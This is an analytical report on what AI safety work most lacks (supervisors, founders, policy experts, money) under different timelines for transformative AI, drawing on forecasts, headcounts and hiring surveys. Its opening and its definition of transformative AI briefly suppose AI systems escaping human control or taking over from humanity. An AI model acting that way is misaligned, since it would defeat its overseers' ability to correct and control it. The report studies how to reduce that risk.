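# Which people and resources AI safety work most lacks, under short and long AI timelines

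## Timelines and the inputs that AI safety work needs

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Its concerns include AI systems that escape human control, small groups that use AI to seize power, and weapons that AI makes easier to build. Universities, charities, government institutes and AI companies employ people to work on these problems. The work depends on researchers who can run experiments, people who know how governments make decisions, organisations that can employ both, and money. All of these are limited, and anyone who wants to reduce the risk has to choose which to add to.

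How best to use money and people in AI safety work depends heavily on when AI will transform the world, which nobody knows. A funder can pay for experiments that finish this year, or endow an institute that will need five years to do its best work. A training programme can recruit engineers who already know machine learning, or undergraduates who will be senior in 2035. An experienced civil servant can move into AI policy now, or spend several more years working towards a post with real authority. The slower option may well be better, provided it produces results before AI has changed the world so much that the plan no longer applies.

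### Transformative AI and its timeline

Forecasters use several terms for the AI they are trying to predict, including "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "human-level AI" and "superintelligence", and they rarely mean the same thing by them. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, uses a term defined by its effects, "transformative AI", for AI capable enough to cause civilisation-scale changes. He gives three examples of such a threshold: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

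These three need not happen in the same year, so the definition picks out a period rather than a day. Ord accepts this vagueness and compares forecasters to hikers looking up at a mountain with its top in cloud. The cloud has no sharp edge, but the hikers can still sensibly plan for being inside it. He chose this threshold because plans that produce results after it are likely to be severely disrupted. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), he called it the deadline for having an impact.

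In this report, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. A single year leaves out much of that distribution, as one of Ord's examples shows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI early, published a distribution for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the date with even odds on either side, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

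Ord divides the same distribution by American presidential terms and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would pick the wrong one about two times in three. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI is even broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

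He gives two reasons why everyone's distribution should be broad. The first is that well-informed people disagree, and a narrow forecast leaves almost no room for the possibility that the others are closer to the truth. The second is that many of those people are unsure themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their curves overlapped a good deal despite very different medians. The first reason seems weaker when forecasts are not independent. If most experts respond to the same few measurements, their agreement or disagreement carries less information than their number suggests. Neither reason determines where most of the probability should lie, and new evidence can shift that quickly.

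### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Such a shift came in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had sent four researchers to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for 11 weeks. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they concluded Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. They thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Their best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

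Within a week Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, had changed its forecast dates. The group tracks three levels of AI ability. Its August 2026 update defines the first, an Automated Coder, as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the second, a Superhuman AI Researcher, as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The third, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, matches the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put even odds on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November all the post's authors thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027.

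Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were taking it too far. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who has long argued for later dates. The table lists each of these forecasts and the event it concerns.

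| Forecaster | Made or stated in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| The same group, quoted by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yielding AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
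| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | The same | About 20% |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ord, in Wiblin | July 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |

An "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems do so faster, so that progress becomes much faster than before. A Superhuman AI Researcher could start one, but transformative AI in Ord's sense also requires the effects to reach the world. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2038 therefore exists because the dates refer to different events. The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause by companies or governments would make them too early, but wouldn't show that the reasoning was wrong.

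The evidence behind the November revisions is hard to check. Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report because it said they could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches the opposite conclusion from other data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam argues that records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show systems completing much shorter pieces of real research than the benchmarks imply. The length of task that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the popular extrapolations predicted. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released comparably detailed figures. The two findings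 could both be correct, since the strongest evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic and the strongest evidence against it comes from OpenAI and Google.

Forecasts like these have also shifted before, so a funder who rebuilt a programme after every revision would finish very little. Kokotajlo's median for AI able to do nearly all remote work was once 2027, then moved later. His median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). On Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts from the public, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, by a count that Ord cites.

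Still, those who expect later arrival have also shortened their timelines considerably. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency with a reputation for caution, said in his November 2026 lectures that much faster gains in capability are likely within a year or two. Erdil's 20% before 2029 is substantial for someone who expects full automation only around 2040. Anyone choosing what to add to AI safety work has equally good reason to take early arrival seriously and to keep plans for the 2030s and 2040s.

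### Three dates to plan against

A smooth distribution is hard to plan with because each part of it covers different circumstances. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, instead uses three scenarios in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027 in the first, 2035 in the second and 2045 in the third. These are the short, medium and long timelines in the sections that follow. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note and its conclusions as tentative.

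If automation comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build transformative AI. Progress would probably come from software improvements alone, and it would be very fast, raising the chance that a single company or government gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Forethought expected governments to have done little by then, with no major American investment in safety research and no binding international agreement. By November 2026 this was beginning to change slightly. Mother Jones describes requirements for independent audits slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and argument in Congress. The safety community would be fairly rich, thanks to its investments in AI companies, but would have little time to spend the money well.

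It is harder to predict who will lead AI development in 2035. The United States would probably still be ahead, though Forethought sees a substantial possibility that China leads, especially if it learns to make its own advanced chips. Newer companies or a government project may have overtaken today's front-runners. Officials and firms would have had years of practice with AI at roughly the current level. Ord adds that 2035 lies in the presidential term after next, by which time unemployment caused by AI could have reached double digits and laws that are politically impossible today could have become ordinary. He also sees a danger specific to this longer timeline, which is that people may have stopped listening to those who warned of imminent catastrophe.

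In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead in AI, which has long been part of ordinary economic life. The safety community has had two more decades to learn and save money, but it might struggle to spend that money well if many others have entered the field or the important decisions are now made in China.

Forethought gives two reasons why progress after automation should be slower the later automation begins. First, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or greater chip production. The software feedback loop runs fastest and is likely to close first, so an early explosion would come mostly from software, while a late one would have to wait for factories. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, automation will arrive later and progress after it will be slower. Slower progress would give institutions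 more warning and more time to use human-level AI for safety work. The inference is plausible, but it concerns averages, and a late breakthrough in software could still produce a sudden jump.

These scenarios have no probabilities attached. How much a given effort would matter if a scenario came true is a separate question from how likely that scenario is.

### The inputs and the size of the field

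An input is anything that safety work uses up or depends on. The main ones are these:

- Technical researchers develop and test ways to make AI systems behave as intended, and to catch the systems that do not.
- Research supervisors and managers choose projects, train newcomers and keep teams productive.
- Strategists work out which dangers matter most and which responses could succeed.
- Founders and organisation builders create the institutions in which everyone else works.
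- Policy experts and people with government experience turn proposals into rules that officials can adopt and enforce.
- Access to the leading developers lets outsiders examine unreleased systems and put findings before the people who build them.
- Money pays for salaries, equipment and new organisations, and grantmakers decide where it goes.
- Computing power lets researchers train and study AI models.
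- AI labour, meaning work done by AI systems and bought with money and computing power, may take over part of what people now do.

METR's study of Anthropic needed several of these at once, including the company's permission to make the measurements and researchers skilled enough to interpret the data.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the fullest count of AI safety workers cited here. McAleese listed the organisations he could find and estimated the number of full-time equivalents at each. His total was about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, compared with his estimate of 300 and 100 in 2022. The larger technical entries include the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30. On the non-technical side, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, the European AI Office has 50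 and the Centre for the Governance of AI has 40.

These figures are rough. McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He concedes that he may have undercounted safety staff at the large developers, where many employees work on safety only part of the time. One reader noticed that his estimates for past years rise with each revision, and suggested that the true current number might be 50 to 100% higher than his estimate, which would put technical staff alone at 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a change of method. Another reader, on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that dozens of organisations were missing.

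The growth rates are less certain than the total. McAleese finds that technical staff grew by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%, which would bring the field to roughly 1,400 people by autumn 2026 if both rates held. But his model assumes that every organisation has had its present headcount since it was founded. It therefore counts 30 safety workers at Google DeepMind in 2010, and it does not count hiring within existing organisations as growth. His figures also give only a total for each organisation, without distinguishing first-year researchers from team leaders.

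## How to tell which input is the constraint

McAleese's headcount shows roughly how many people work on AI safety, but a thousand people may get little done because they lack ten more with the right skills. The constraint is the input with the highest marginal value, which is the extra risk reduction from one more unit of it, given how much there is of everything else. A researcher and a dollar are not comparable units, so the usual comparison is between one more worker and the money that would pay that worker's salary.

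An input can be indispensable without being the constraint. AI safety research would stop without the junior researchers who run most of the experiments, yet an additional junior researcher may find nobody to work for. High salaries are not a reliable sign of a constraint either. Competition between AI companies may keep machine learning engineers' salaries high even if safety organisations have all the engineers they can use. Unfilled vacancies can also mislead, because a post may stay open when the pay is too low or the job description too narrow. Some shortages never produce a vacancy at all. For example, the field may lack people to found new organisations, but nobody advertises for founders.

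### "Talent-constrained" and "funding-constrained"

The argument over which input is scarcest developed in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Around 2012, the movement had plenty of interested people but very little money. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recalled in its *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* that the charity's staff started on about £15,000 a year. Many supporters chose to "earn to give", taking well-paid jobs so they could donate much of their salaries.

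Soon some organisations claimed to have the opposite problem. *On the concept of talent constrained organizations*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, defines an organisation as talent-constrained if it would turn down enough money to hire several ordinary staff in order to get one outstanding person. The post also discusses the obvious objection that such an organisation could offer that person more money. This might not work because, among other reasons, colleagues would resent it, donors dislike large salaries, or there are no suitable people to hire. The head of MIRI, an early AI safety institute, replied that all three reasons applied there and admitted to having resisted higher salaries.

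80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would create much more progress than the money for that worker's salary. AI safety was one of its examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for safety research, and the funder Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it thought was enough to cover the remaining good proposals. Other rich donors wanted to fund more work, but the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested, so higher salaries would not have helped much.

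More people heard the phrase "talent-constrained" than learned its definition. *The career and the community* (2019) describes how the phrase misled able people, especially recent graduates without experience, who then could not find jobs in the movement and became disillusioned. 80,000 Hours had already accepted part of the blame in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (November 2018), which argued that fields lack specific skills and hardly ever lack talent in general. For AI, it listed four roles, which very few graduates could fill: researchers able to do field-defining work, operations staff who could run a small non-profit, strategy researchers who could clarify confused questions, and policy experts with the standing to take influential government posts.

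80,000 Hours also stopped suggesting that the constraint is either people or money. An organisation may be short of both, or of neither. For example, it may have cash and good applicants but no manager with time to direct them. The balance also changes over time. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd wrote that he had once expected money to grow faster than the number of people able to spend it, then thought the trend was reversing, until donors' investments rose sharply in value.

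### One more supervisor

An input can have no marginal value. Suppose a field has 100 supervisors, 600 junior researchers and enough money to employ 700 people at equal salaries. Each supervisor can direct four juniors, so the field can use only 400 of the 600. It employs 500 people in total, leaving 200 juniors without a place and 200 salaries unspent.

One more junior would only lengthen the queue, and one more dollar would go unspent. One more supervisor would start work with four of the waiting juniors, so five more people would be working. In percentage terms, 1% more supervisors means 1% more people at work, while 1% more juniors or money adds no one. Economists call these ratios elasticities, and 80,000 Hours also used them to state its definition in 2015.

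The constraint changes once people address it. With 40 more supervisors, the field employs 140 supervisors and 560 juniors and has spent its whole budget. Hiring another supervisor would mean employing one fewer junior, so the total would stay at 700. A funder who kept paying to train supervisors would no longer be addressing a shortage. Money is now the constraint, because funding five more salaries would let the field employ another supervisor and four more juniors.

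Real teams are less rigid than this. A supervisor can take on a fifth junior, who will get less attention. Suppose a fifth junior does half as much useful work as each of the first four, and a sixth does a quarter as much. The field can now employ all 600 juniors and spend its whole budget, and the supervisors and juniors together do the work of 575 fully supervised people (100 + 400 + 50 + 25). Replacing a sixth junior with another supervisor on the same salary would raise output by the work of four people. Supervisors are still the constraint, but extra juniors add some output even without more supervisors.

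Money can also partly replace supervisors, by attracting experienced managers from other industries or buying AI tools that answer juniors' simpler questions. The more easily inputs replace one another, the less it matters which is scarcest. 80,000 Hours gave a reason to expect limits on how far money can replace people in research. Donors can hardly tell from day to day whether a researcher is making progress, so they need people who already care about the problem, since a salary won't make them care.

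### Asking leaders what they lack

When the numbers aren't all known, as they are in the example, the easiest way to look for a shortage is to ask the people who hire. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (2024) asked 25 people at a meeting of leaders from effective altruism's community-building organisations to rate, from 1 to 7, how valuable it would be to recruit for various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy had the highest average rating, 6.8, and philosophical training had the lowest, 3.0. Management, government and policy expertise, and media experience also scored highly, while many technical skills scored lower.

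These scores do not rank what AI safety lacks, because the question was about the whole movement, which also works on global health and farm animals. The same respondents thought that only about 27% of its resources should go to AI. The organisers had chosen attendees with decisions about branding and funding in mind, which may have raised the scores for leadership and media skills. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two later wrote that they had felt rushed. A shortened version sent to other organisations got only seven replies. Even with a better sample, a score of 6.8 would not measure how much one more leader would add or how hard that leader would be to find.

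The answers also depend on whose needs the leaders have in mind. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 37 leaders could each pick up to six kinds of talent they would need more of over five years. For the movement as a whole, 23 picked government and policy experts, more than picked anything else. Only seven picked them for their own organisation, which put these experts well down that list. The order can also change quickly, as experience in operations, the work of running an organisation day to day, moved from the middle of that list in 2017 to the top in 2018.

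### Asking how much money a hire is worth

A score from 1 to 7 has no unit, so some surveys have asked leaders to value hires in money. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) asked leaders how much compensation they would need if a typical recent hire became unavailable to everyone for three years. The median answer was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. A few very large answers raised the average for senior hires to $7.6 million, or $3.6 million without one outlier.

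80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018) later warned against reading these sums as the value of hiring someone new. The leaders were valuing people they had already found, trained and learned to trust, which takes senior staff time, and a new hire may still not work out. An organisation may also name a high figure because it has no good use for more money. In the supervisor example, a leader with 200 unspent salaries could give up 195 of them for one supervisor and still end up with five more people at work, but that does not mean the supervisor does the work of 195 people.

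The 2017 survey included a rough check on these figures. The median leader thought doubling the organisation's funding would let it do 28% more good, and doubling its pool of talent would let it do 40% more. This favours people over money. But marginal value is about small additions, and a doubling is a large one. The question also left out what either doubling would cost.

In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked about this comparison in three ways. For a senior post, respondents on average valued hiring their first-choice candidate instead of their second at about $455,000, filling the post instead of leaving it empty at $1.45 million, and having a new person of the same ability join the movement at $7.3 million. The largest figure is 16 times the smallest. Respondents' answers to the same question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

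The $455,000 figure is more useful to a candidate who would displace someone almost as good, while the $7.3 million figure is more useful to a programme that brings new people into the field. Neither is precise enough to base a budget on, but the consistently higher figures for senior staff probably reflect a real difference.

### How a post can have hundreds of applicants and stay empty

Counts of vacancies and applicants record what employers and candidates did, so nobody has to guess at a dollar value. But the two counts can conflict. AI safety organisations report both hundreds of applicants, which suggests a surplus of people, and long-unfilled posts, which suggest a shortage, sometimes for the same job.

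In the supervisor example, all 200 unplaced juniors might apply for one supervisor's post, and the employer might rightly reject them all. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, reports something similar for generalist jobs such as operations. Many of these openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations, although the review's evidence for this is anecdotal. Applicant counts also exaggerate how many people are available, because the same people apply for many jobs. If the same 300 people apply for each of 20 posts and only ten of those people are suitable, every post has 300 applicants, but at least ten posts stay empty.

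Employers may also turn away people who could do the job. 80,000 Hours noted in a 2018 post that a single bad hire can undo the work of several good ones. Managers who are unsure about a candidate may therefore prefer to leave the role open. Small teams can also train only a few newcomers at a time. One reader of the post suggested calling the problem an "organizational capacity bottleneck" instead of a shortage of talent. Another distinguished senior roles, where organisations would take almost anyone who met a very high standard, from junior roles, where there are more good applicants than managers can supervise.

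Raising pay may be a surprisingly expensive way to attract staff. 80,000 Hours imagined an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh. If fairness requires the same rise for everyone, the rises for the existing staff add up to one full salary, so hiring the newcomer effectively costs about twice the old salary.

*80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a more sceptical explanation. One participant observed that companies facing urgent demand hire slightly unpolished people and train them. If AI safety organisations do not, outsiders may reasonably conclude that they already have enough applicants to choose from. This is a fair challenge to any employer whose managers have time to train new staff. Where nobody has that time, selectivity is weaker evidence against a real need, and the same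 participant allowed that the organisations might lack management capacity.

Employers could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing why they rejected candidates. The number of good enough candidates they turned away for lack of a supervisor or money for a salary would be much better evidence of the constraint than the total number of applications.

### Interviews and the thin public record

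Interviewers can ask for those reasons and, unlike surveys, can follow up on vague answers. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and concluded that a lack of senior people to supervise juniors is a major bottleneck for technical organisations. But 23 interviews cannot establish how common a problem is, and MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions.

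MATS also chose which organisations to approach and held fewer interviews about governance. It trains people whom such employers might hire, which gives it good contacts and some interest in the answer. When a reader asked how well the findings of its 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

There is hardly any published evidence on several other kinds of people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reviews every document that could be found in late April 2026, mostly from the previous three years. It found "close to zero" public information about hiring needs at policy and governance organisations, and the fullest post on the subject dated from 2023. It found anecdotes about leaders and founders but no systematic data. The review guesses that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year, and it cites no incubator that has published figures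 on whether good founders are scarce.

The existing material comes from very few publishers. The review's section on grantmakers relies heavily on posts by staff at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and its other sections rely heavily on MATS and Ryan Kidd, who works there. The review's author had been in the field for only four months and sought comments from more experienced people to compensate. The search may also have missed sources. The review gives a 2023 estimate as the latest good count of people in the field, although McAleese had published his count in 2025.

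These gaps bias the evidence towards technical research. An organisation that trains technical researchers has good reason to find out what their employers need, but nobody has done the same for founders. A shortage of leaders is also easy to miss from outside. If a director leaves and no replacement can be found, a researcher may take over out of duty, which fills the post without ending the shortage. The lack of data on founders and policy experts is therefore very weak evidence that the field has enough of them.

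### Hiring needs two or twenty years ahead

Even good data on all these groups would mostly describe present needs. 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2018 that organisations often talk about their constraints over the next year or so, while someone investing in a career should care about the next 5 to 20 years. Its 2018 survey and Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey both asked about the next five years, but neither question specified when to assume transformative AI would arrive. A leader who expected it in three years and one who expected it in thirty could give management the same score while picturing quite different jobs.

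In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders an unusual question about timing, and half of those who answered would have given up two suitable hires in two years' time in exchange for their most recent hire. Taken literally, their answers imply that they valued a person now at least 41% more than the same person a year later. The median organisation in the 2017 survey discounted donations much less steeply, at 14% a year. Some of the difference may come from the training and trust that the most recent hire already had. The answers show how impatient employers were, but not which skills they would want at each date.

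MATS asked its interviewees to look ahead, and many expected needs to change within two to five years as AI takes over more of the technical work. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists forecasts of changing needs among the information that its author wanted and could not find. In a better survey, leaders would say whom they would hire next if AI systems could do all AI research by the end of 2027, and then answer the same question for 2045. No survey has yet included this pair of questions. A leader who wanted one experienced manager for the earlier date might prefer five promising students for the later one.

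## Why the same work is worth more early or late

A year of research, training or fundraising can be worth several times more at one date than at another, even if the same person does it equally well. Ord gave five reasons for this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), with AI as his main example of a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. One of them, nearsightedness (the difficulty of seeing distant dangers clearly), favours waiting. The other four (course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth) favour starting early, though each applies to different work.

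When Ord wrote, experts expected advanced AI much later than they do now. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and 2050 among respondents who ranked in the top 100 AI researchers. Ord therefore planned for 25 to 35 years. He advised people to spend the first decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and to leave most research on specific risks until later. That order makes little sense if only a year or two remains, but the five effects still apply, though their relative importance changes.

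### Nearsightedness

Ord imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may discover that AI was not the greatest risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She could not have known any of this at the start, but waiting would have made her less dependent on luck. Later researchers may also have better tools. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, though he offered no data for the figure.

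Nearsightedness matters most for technical researchers, because their results often apply to only one kind of system. Money, political influence and supporters lose less value because people can redirect them once the danger is clearer. Ord still wanted some specific research done early, because it could show whether a risk was credible, earn the subject academic standing, and give a young movement something concrete to raise money for.

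The loss also depends on how far ahead researchers are looking. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord notes that nine years earlier there were no large language models and no transformers, the type of neural network behind them. A safety technique designed in early 2017 for the systems of the day is useful now only if it still works after that change, and a technique designed now for 2035 would have to remain useful for about as long. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the systems that do it will probably resemble those that researchers can already study, so the difficulty of seeing ahead is a much weaker reason to delay work.

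### Course setting, self-improvement and growth

Course setting means finding out that an effort is going in the wrong direction and redirecting it. An earlier correction is worth more because more of the later work benefits from it. Ord's example is a movement that builds up specialists in one risk when it should be building general skills. Every year of delay adds more of the wrong specialists. Early work by strategists is therefore valuable if funders and managers act on it.

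Self-improvement, in Ord's sense, is a lasting gain in a person's or organisation's abilities that needs little upkeep. Ord's examples include a university degree, better time management, political influence and anything that makes an organisation more efficient or less likely to collapse. A degree is usually worth more at the beginning of a career than near the end, because the graduate has more years to use it. Starting early matters most for managers, research supervisors and policy staff, whose skills and standing take years to build. Self-improvement should come before other work, but if AI timelines are very short, there may be no time left to use the new skill.

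Growth means using work now to obtain more work later. Invested money might earn a few percent a year above inflation and pay for twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruitment can increase the supply of labour much faster. Ord expected a movement to grow by more than 10% a year until the easiest people to reach had joined, then level off. He thought an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work. This favours early effort by founders, recruiters and trainers, but Ord also warned that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its core values or fall apart.

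Ord distinguishes growth that continues from growth that soon stops. An organisation that goes from raising $10,000 a year to $1 million a year and then stays there has in effect made one large improvement.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a direct reply to Ord, shows how much this assumption matters. It compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, using median estimates from a handful of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If extra work now had no influence on how much others did later, work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable, partly because fewer people would have time to contribute to it. If work instead attracted more work, growing exponentially until AI arrived, work aimed at late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt considered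 both assumptions extreme and expected the truth to lie between them. Replacing one researcher's estimates with another's could also have reversed the result.

Nobody has tested whether Ord's advice for the decade after 2014 was right. In 2026 an editor at the Effective Altruism Forum republicised the essay and asked readers whether it was. One reader complained that people and resources had several times been pulled out of successful efforts at growth. Another said that people who worry about early AI have more influence on the discussion than the probability of early AI justifies. These are a few readers' opinions, and a proper answer would require estimating what a decade spent differently would have produced.

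### Pay-off lag

Ord's 2014 argument used a planning horizon of decades. When the date is uncertain, every slow project might finish too late. Let V be the value of a project that finishes in time, L its pay-off lag in years, and T the number of years until transformative AI. If a late project is worth nothing, its expected value is

V × P(T > L),

where P(T > L) is the probability that transformative AI takes longer than L years to arrive.

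Ord uses the example of writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, get a contract, write it, wait for publication and give readers a year or more to act on it. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive by then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord hesitated to write his earlier book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, because he feared AI was too close. He now thinks he was wrong to give the same argument so much weight against writing another.

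The book loses much more value under Kokotajlo's forecast. The median was four years away when Ord described it, so a project with a four-year lag loses half its value. A five-year project keeps about 45%, if we interpolate between Kokotajlo's published figures for four years and for the end of the next presidential term. The table applies the formula to the points Ord reports for both forecasts, which concern slightly different events.

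| Share of value left | Lag on Ord's forecast | Lag on Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 years | 1 year |
| 50% | 12 years | 4 years |
| 10% | About 100 years | About 25 years |

Kokotajlo now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than not to happen before 2029. If that is the cut-off instead, a project with a lag of just over two years loses more than half its value.

These discounts can be smaller than they sound. To match a project that has its effect immediately, a five-year project needs to be 1.25 times as valuable on Ord's forecast and about 2.2 times on Kokotajlo's. According to the summary in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a loss of 20% or even 50% hardly matters if the slow project would have 10 or 100 times the impact. That is true, but it helps only if such projects exist and someone can recognise them in advance. Ord's examples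 are encouraging. Giving What We Can, which he helped launch in 2009 to encourage charitable giving, has more than 10,000 members, and AI governance grew from an idea that he could not follow ten years ago into a field with hundreds of practitioners. But these projects succeeded, and the value V of a new organisation has to include the likelihood that it fails.

The formula also assumes that a late project is worthless, which is too harsh in some cases. If a late project keeps a fraction r of its value, the expected value becomes

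V × [P(T > L) + r × P(T ≤ L)].

With r at 0.3, the book keeps about 62% of its value on Kokotajlo's forecast instead of 45%.

Vladimir Nesov gives a reason to think r is above zero for research. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), he argues that people can hand unfinished research to AI systems, which may complete it quickly. The better people understand the research beforehand, the better they can direct the AI and the less they depend on its judgement. He mainly has in mind agent foundations, the theoretical study of how intelligent systems reason and pursue goals, which may be decades from practical use if only humans work on it.

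Readers of the post objected that company leaders may decide what their AI researchers work on, so an agenda those leaders do not respect might never get any computing power. Another reader replied that outsiders could pursue it with publicly available models, which works only as long as companies keep releasing models close to their best. Readers also warned that a flawed theory could mislead the AI that inherits it. Nobody has measured r for any kind of research, but one sceptic guessed that short timelines make such research a tenth as useful. If r is 0.1, the five-year project keeps about half its value on Kokotajlo's forecast, so the partial benefit barely matters.

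In other cases the formula overstates a project's value. It counts a project that finishes a week before transformative AI as much as one that finishes ten years before, although an organisation or a newly trained researcher needs time to do any good. The formula also treats the date as fixed. A treaty that slowed AI development would improve the chance that slow projects, including the treaty itself, finish in time.

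### When training someone pays back

For training, the time left after the lag matters as much as the lag itself. Suppose a researcher gives up one year of work to train a newcomer. The newcomer starts contributing two years after the training began and then produces a fraction q of the trainer's output. By the end of a horizon of H years, the newcomer has done q × (H − 2) years of work, measured in the trainer's output, and the training has cost one year. The gain exceeds the cost only if

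H > 2 + 1/q.

A newcomer as productive as the trainer (q = 1) makes up for the trainer's lost work after three years, one half as productive after four, and one a quarter as productive after six. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why advice differs so much across the three scenarios. If full automation arrives by the end of 2027, someone who starts training at the end of 2026 has only a year, which is too short for even the best trainee to make up for that work. If it arrives at the end of 2035, the trainee has nine years, and one with q = 1/2 would produce three and a half years of work in return for the one the trainer gave up.

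The decision to train should depend on the whole range of forecast dates, not only on whether the median falls after the break-even point. Suppose the horizon is equally likely to be 3 or 12 years and q is one half. Training then reduces the total work done by half a year in the short case and increases it by four years in the long one, an average gain of 1.75 years. The long tail in most forecasts can therefore justify training even when it is quite likely to reduce the total.

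The fraction q should include only work that would not have happened otherwise. If the newcomer would have entered the field a year later without help, the training adds at most one year of their work, so in this example it can at best break even. If the newcomer ends up among the 200 juniors waiting for a supervisor in the earlier example, q is zero and the training does not break even over any horizon.

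The result changes considerably if trainees train others. In 80,000 Hours' *The haste consideration* (2012), Matt Wage guessed that, with less than two years of full effort, most people could persuade someone at least as effective as themselves to join effective altruism. If the recruits then did the same, the number of people would double every two years. The table compares three policies, assuming everyone is equally productive. In the last column, each person spends one year training a newcomer and the next year working, then repeats the cycle, and the newcomers do the same.

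| Horizon | Work done if nobody trains | If one person trains one newcomer | If everyone trains a newcomer every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 5 years | 5 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | 17 years | 31 years |

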